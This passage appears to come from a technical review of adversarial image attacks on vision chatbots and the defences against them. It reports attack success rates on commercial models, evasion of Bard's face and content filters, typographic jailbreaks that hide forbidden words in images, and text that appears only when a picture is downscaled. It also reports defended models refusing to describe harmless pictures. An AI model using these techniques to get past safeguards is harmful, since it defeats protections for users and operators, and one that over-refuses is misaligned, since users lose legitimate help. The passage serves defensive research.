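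MirrorCheck takes roughly 15 seconds per image on an RTX A6000, about 500 times as long as the full response-profile detector. Captioning the image takes 0.2 seconds, generating a new image from the caption takes 5, and comparing the two images takes 10. Checking a million images a day would keep about 174 of these graphics cards fully occupied, whereas the response-profile detector would need less than half of one A100. The difference between the cards can explain only a small part of the gap.

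Fares and colleagues write that cutting the image generator from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total time to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss in detection. This figure seems to leave out the comparison step, since generating the image in a fifth of the steps would take about 1 second and the caption adds 0.2 seconds. With the comparison included, the total would be about 11 seconds unless that step also becomes faster.

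The amount of computation JailGuard adds depends on the chatbot, because the chatbot has to generate a separate answer for each of the four or eight altered copies of the image. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. JailGuard also has to compare the answers before the chatbot can safely release one, so the user can't watch the reply appear word by word.

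VALD avoids much of this extra computation by comparing embeddings first and generating more answers only if the embeddings disagree. If 5% of clean images failed the first check and each of those needed ten answers, the model would generate about one and a half answers per image on average. NEARSIDE adds even less computation, because it uses a hidden state that the language model computes anyway.

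Diffusion purification is slow because the model has to run once for every denoising step. The image generator in MirrorCheck takes about a tenth of a second per step. At that speed, the 350 steps that CIDER uses to clean a picture would take 35 seconds, though a smaller diffusion model would be quicker. Lee and Kim's purifier needed more than 36 seconds per picture. DiffCAP cuts roughly two-thirds of DiffPure's steps, which is useful, but even a few seconds is a long wait before a chatbot starts to answer.

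### Refusing harmless requests

A defence that refuses whenever it suspects a jailbreak will also refuse some ordinary users. The number depends on the model as well as the defence. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, JailGuard lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary questions by 6% and that of the larger MiniGPT-4 by 75%.

Defences that don't examine the image can have the same fault. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) studied two of them in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*. One fine-tunes the model on harmful and harmless instructions, and the other adds a safety warning to the prompt. Both look very good by the usual measure, the attack success rate. On FigStep, a collection of pictures with harmful instructions written in them, fine-tuning cut the rate for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 93% to zero, and the added warning cut it for CogVLM from 85% to zero.

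Guo, Jiao and colleagues then gave the defended models harmless pictures and asked only for a description. The models often refused. They also refused many questions from a jailbreak collection, even though the collection's creators had reworded these questions to remove anything harmful. Some refusals of the reworded questions may have been reasonable, because a few made no sense without their original pictures, but that doesn't explain the refusals to describe harmless pictures.

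Refusals are also hard to count. Many studies search the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a model can apologise and still answer the question. Guo, Jiao and colleagues demonstrated this by telling three models to answer every question and then apologise. The measured attack success rate on FigStep fell almost to zero, although the instruction did nothing to stop the models from answering. On MM-Vet's ordinary questions, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of one model, InternVL2, fell only slightly.

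Using another model as the judge doesn't solve the measurement problem. When Guo, Jiao and colleagues compared phrase-matching with the safety classifier Llama Guard, the two agreed about as often as they would by chance. To measure how much a defence harms normal use, an operator would do better to check whether users still get correct answers to ordinary questions.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues found a better balance by having a separate language model, Llama 3.1, check the written request before it was passed to LLaVA-1.5. The 8-billion-parameter version let through only 0.7% of one collection of harmful requests about ordinary photos. On FigStep, where much of the harmful content is in the picture, it let through 26%, or 8% after a warning about the kind of harm to expect. Such a check causes fewer wrongful refusals because it ignores the image and so doesn't react to its harmless features.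 But this also means it can't protect a user who asks an innocent question about an adversarial picture.

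## What is known about these defences in deployed chatbots?

Outsiders can rarely see what a company does to an uploaded picture before its commercial chatbot processes it. In 2026, researchers used altered pictures to make OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describe a scene of their choosing 60–73% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 97–99% of the time. Any defences in place didn't stop most of the attacks, but outsiders can't tell from the replies whether either company compresses pictures, purifies them or screens them for perturbations, because a chatbot with a weak defence can respond exactly like one with none.

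### Google's Bard in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, an early study of commercial chatbots that is now mainly of historical interest. They couldn't compute gradients for Bard, so they optimised 100 pictures on three open vision encoders at once, pushing each picture's embedding away from the original's with a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot misidentified the main object, as when Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face.

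Three other chatbots were then shown the same pictures. The table gives the percentage that each one described wrongly or refused to describe.

| Chatbot | Attacked, wrong | Attacked, refused | Clean, wrong | Clean, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bing Chat | 26 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4V | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERNIE Bot | 86 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In a smaller trial with 20 pictures, attacking all three encoders together fooled Bard four times, while attacking a single encoder fooled it at most once. Attacking complete open chatbots, including their language models, worked on only 10 of 100 pictures. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial and open chatbots differ less in their vision encoders than in their language models.

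Bing Chat's refusals are the closest thing to a visible detector in these results. According to Dong and colleagues, it rejected pictures because it detected noise in them. But they didn't test clean pictures with random noise added, so Bing Chat may have been reacting to poor picture quality rather than to attacks. Of the 70 pictures it accepted, it described 26 (37%) incorrectly.

Bard had two filters, one that refused pictures of human faces and one that refused violent or pornographic pictures. Attacks on them show what can happen when an attacker targets a detector that a company keeps secret, although neither filter checked for perturbations. To get past the face filter, Dong and colleagues altered photos so that three public face detectors no longer found a face. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, Bard described 4% of the photos from one collection and 8% from another. With changes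 of up to 32/255, it described 7% and 38%. An attack on the other filter got 36 of 100 violent or pornographic pictures through.

These results have no baseline for unmodified pictures, so some of the pictures might have passed without any changes. The face filter was harder to evade with 1024×1024 photos than with 250×250 ones. Shrinking a large photo averages neighbouring pixels, which may have weakened the perturbation, though the two photo collections differ in other ways. A company that added a secret detector for perturbations could face the same kind of attack, especially if it used a published method with a public encoder.

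### Stronger attacks on newer chatbots

M-Attack (2025) repeatedly crops the picture and pulls each crop's embedding towards that of a crop from a target picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that even heavily overlapping crops gave almost unrelated gradients. A vision transformer divides each crop into patches at different places, and a small shift can change the gradient completely. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at every step. This resembles the averaging that attackers use against random defences, so the attack may also still work after the chatbot company resizes or crops the picture.

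The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on 100 pairs of original and target pictures, with a budget of 16/255. SSA-CWA is the optimisation method that Dong and colleagues used on Bard.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| SSA-CWA | 11 | 12 | 17 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2, optimised on two more open models | 73 | 75 | 99 |

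These chatbots would seem almost immune if they were tested only with AttackVLM. Attacks are still less effective when the perturbation is small, and at 4/255 none of them worked well on the two GPT-6 models.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,000 pairs. The attack matches the middle layers of open encoders as well as the final embedding. It starts from a coarse version of the target picture, then adds detail. It succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.4, 70% on Gemini 3.1 and 77% on Claude 4.7.

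These rates depend on how closely the answer has to match the target. A language model compared the chatbot's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture, and a similarity of 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8, the rates fell to 18%, 26% and 31%. In many of the attacks, the chatbot's description evidently matched the target's main subject but not its details.

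*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) measured how the perturbation budget affects the attack's success rate. The attack covers parts of the image, asks a model to describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation in the regions that affect the description most. The table shows the success rates at a more lenient similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
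|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

This version of the attack sent 121 queries to the target chatbot to prepare each picture, which cost about 15 to 21 cents. Another version sent all its queries to an open model, Qwen3-VL, instead and succeeded 93%, 81% and 64% of the time at 16/255. A company therefore can't count on noticing a run of suspicious uploads while an attacker prepares a picture.

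Models that reason before answering are also vulnerable. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3. The model's output sometimes mentioned strange visual artefacts, but its final answer still described the scene the attacker had chosen.

### Adding compression, noise or blur

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also applied simple defences to 50 of their pictures before giving them to GPT-4o and GPT-5, in addition to any processing by OpenAI. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, and pixel averaging replaces it with their mean.

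| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, Q=90 | 90% | 96% |
| JPEG, Q=80 | 94% | 90% |
| JPEG, Q=70 | 92% | 92% |
| Resizing to 512×512 | 92% | 96% |
| Resizing to 768×768 | 90% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Pixel averaging | 62% | 56% |

With only 50 pictures, the small differences between the JPEG results and the undefended ones could easily be due to chance. JPEG did no better here than it had against attacks that ruined captions on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Resizing also had little effect, but the pictures were originally 224×224, so this test enlarged them. Companies shrink large uploads, which discards much more detail than enlarging.

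Pixel averaging worked best, removing about two-fifths of the attack's effect on GPT-5. This estimate assumes a clean baseline close to zero, which is reasonable because the weakest attacks in the study succeeded at most 4% of the time on GPT-5. But the attacker hadn't prepared for averaging or noise, and one who had would probably do better. The test also didn't include diffusion purification, the most effective defence against large perturbations on open models.

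In a separate test, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy selected 100 altered pictures and uploaded them by hand to the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, where the attacks succeeded 92% of the time. The same method averaged 79% in their main test, so they may have favoured pictures that had already worked. Even so, the web versions' own processing left many of the attacks intact.

### Why a failed attack doesn't reveal a defence

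Zhang and colleagues optimised self-interpreting images on MiniGPT-4, but the images did not make GPT-4o's answers more positive (23%, against 28% for clean pictures). They suggested two causes, unknown preprocessing and a different encoder. Either could defeat a perturbation even if OpenAI did not intend it as a defence. A deliberate filter that removed the perturbation would also produce this result.

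The pictures may still have affected GPT-4o. Those meant to produce neutral answers did so 83% of the time, up from 67% for clean pictures. Perhaps the perturbations made GPT-4o's answers blander, which would also explain the fall in positive ones. Giving GPT-4o pictures with the same amount of random noise would have tested this.

An attack can also fail because it is weak, so its failure is not necessarily evidence of strong defences. Wang and colleagues tried an earlier attack called COA, which never succeeded on any of six commercial models, but it also succeeded no more than 0.3% of the time on six open models with no defence. Their own attack succeeded between 61% and 93% of the time on the same commercial models.

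The same attack can give different results on closely related models. M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, but 44% on Claude 4.6 in Wang and colleagues' test, even though the latter used a stricter threshold. The two teams may have used different versions of Claude 4.6, and they worded the request for a description differently. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe Claude as inherently more robust, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests a later Claude model was far easier to attack than the GPT-6 models. A ranking of companies based on any one of these studies would be unreliable.

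Differences between encoders can also look like protection. Zini and colleagues found it far easier to make Granite-Vision give a chosen description of a picture than Phi-3.5-Vision, although neither model had a defence. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) argues that attacks transfer less well to commercial models because these differ more from the open models on which attackers optimise. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure the difference directly.

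Researchers could narrow down the explanations with better controls. Uploading pictures at a size the service leaves unchanged would rule out resizing. Researchers could also compare adversarial pictures with equally noisy ones. If refusals rose only for the adversarial pictures, that would suggest a detector was deliberately screening them. Purification would be harder to distinguish from an unfamiliar encoder, because the chatbot would answer normally in either case.

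A successful attack doesn't prove that a company has no defence. In the test on GPT-5, JPEG compression at Q=90 didn't noticeably change the attack's success rate. If OpenAI already compressed every upload at that quality, an outsider couldn't tell from success rates alone.

### Readable text in a picture

An attacker can also write words in a picture. Jain and colleagues list such typographic attacks among the ways to exploit a model's ability to follow instructions. These attacks were less of a concern with early open models. Zhang and colleagues found that instructions written in a picture had no effect on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which couldn't read even black text on a white background. Chatbots have since become better at reading text in images, including an attacker's instructions.

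Mild JPEG compression leaves such text intact, and even quite faint letters can survive it. For example, if the strokes of large letters make whole 8×8 blocks 3 brightness levels darker than their surroundings, only the lowest-frequency coefficient of each block changes, by 24. The standard table at Q=75 rounds that coefficient to a multiple of 8, so the change survives in full. A chatbot might not be able to read letters that faint even without compression.

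Detectors that look for fragile embeddings are also poorly suited to this attack, because a picture containing text is an ordinary picture. An operator would instead need to read the text and decide whether the chatbot should act on it.

A 2025 contest showed how attackers can split a request between a message and an image. According to Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, the company Gray Swan invited people to attack six vision models over 32 days. The winner, Jay Rana, put words such as "bomb" in the image and referred to them in his message only as "the item in the image". A filter that checked only the message would have found no forbidden words.

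Judges confirmed 14,448 jailbreaks. Croft's 7.5% success rate is a share of all 193,309 conversational turns, and a single attack could take several turns. As a share of the 41,233 official submissions, the rate would be about 35%. Neither figure isolates the effect of text in pictures, because contestants also used role-play, such as Rana asking the models to play Sherlock Holmes, and other tricks that work without a picture.

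### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Resizing can weaken a perturbation, but it can also help an attacker by revealing text that a person can't see in the full-size picture. Suppose a service shrinks pictures to a quarter of their width and height by keeping one pixel from each 4×4 square. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps needs to change only those. The changes affect about 6% of the original picture, where they may look like faint specks, but the chatbot receives only the changed pixels.

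How much of an attacker's change survives resizing depends heavily on the method. If the attacker darkens one pixel in the four-by-four square by 160 levels, a service that keeps only that pixel passes on the full change. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, averages the middle four pixels at this scale when used without extra smoothing. If the altered pixel is one of those four, the change shrinks to 40 levels, though the attacker could darken all four. Averaging all 16 pixels would shrink a one-pixel change to 10 levels.

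The amount of shrinking also matters. When Anthropic shrinks a 3840×2160 picture to 2576×1449 for Claude, about 45% of the pixels would remain even if the software simply kept some pixels and discarded the rest. An attacker would find it hard to alter that many without a person noticing. Larger pictures shrink more, which gives an attacker more room to hide text.

JPEG compression after resizing wouldn't help, because by then the hidden message is ordinary readable text. The operator can use a resizing method that averages over every pixel, and run any text filter on the resized picture instead of the original. Showing users the resized picture would also let them see what the chatbot receives.
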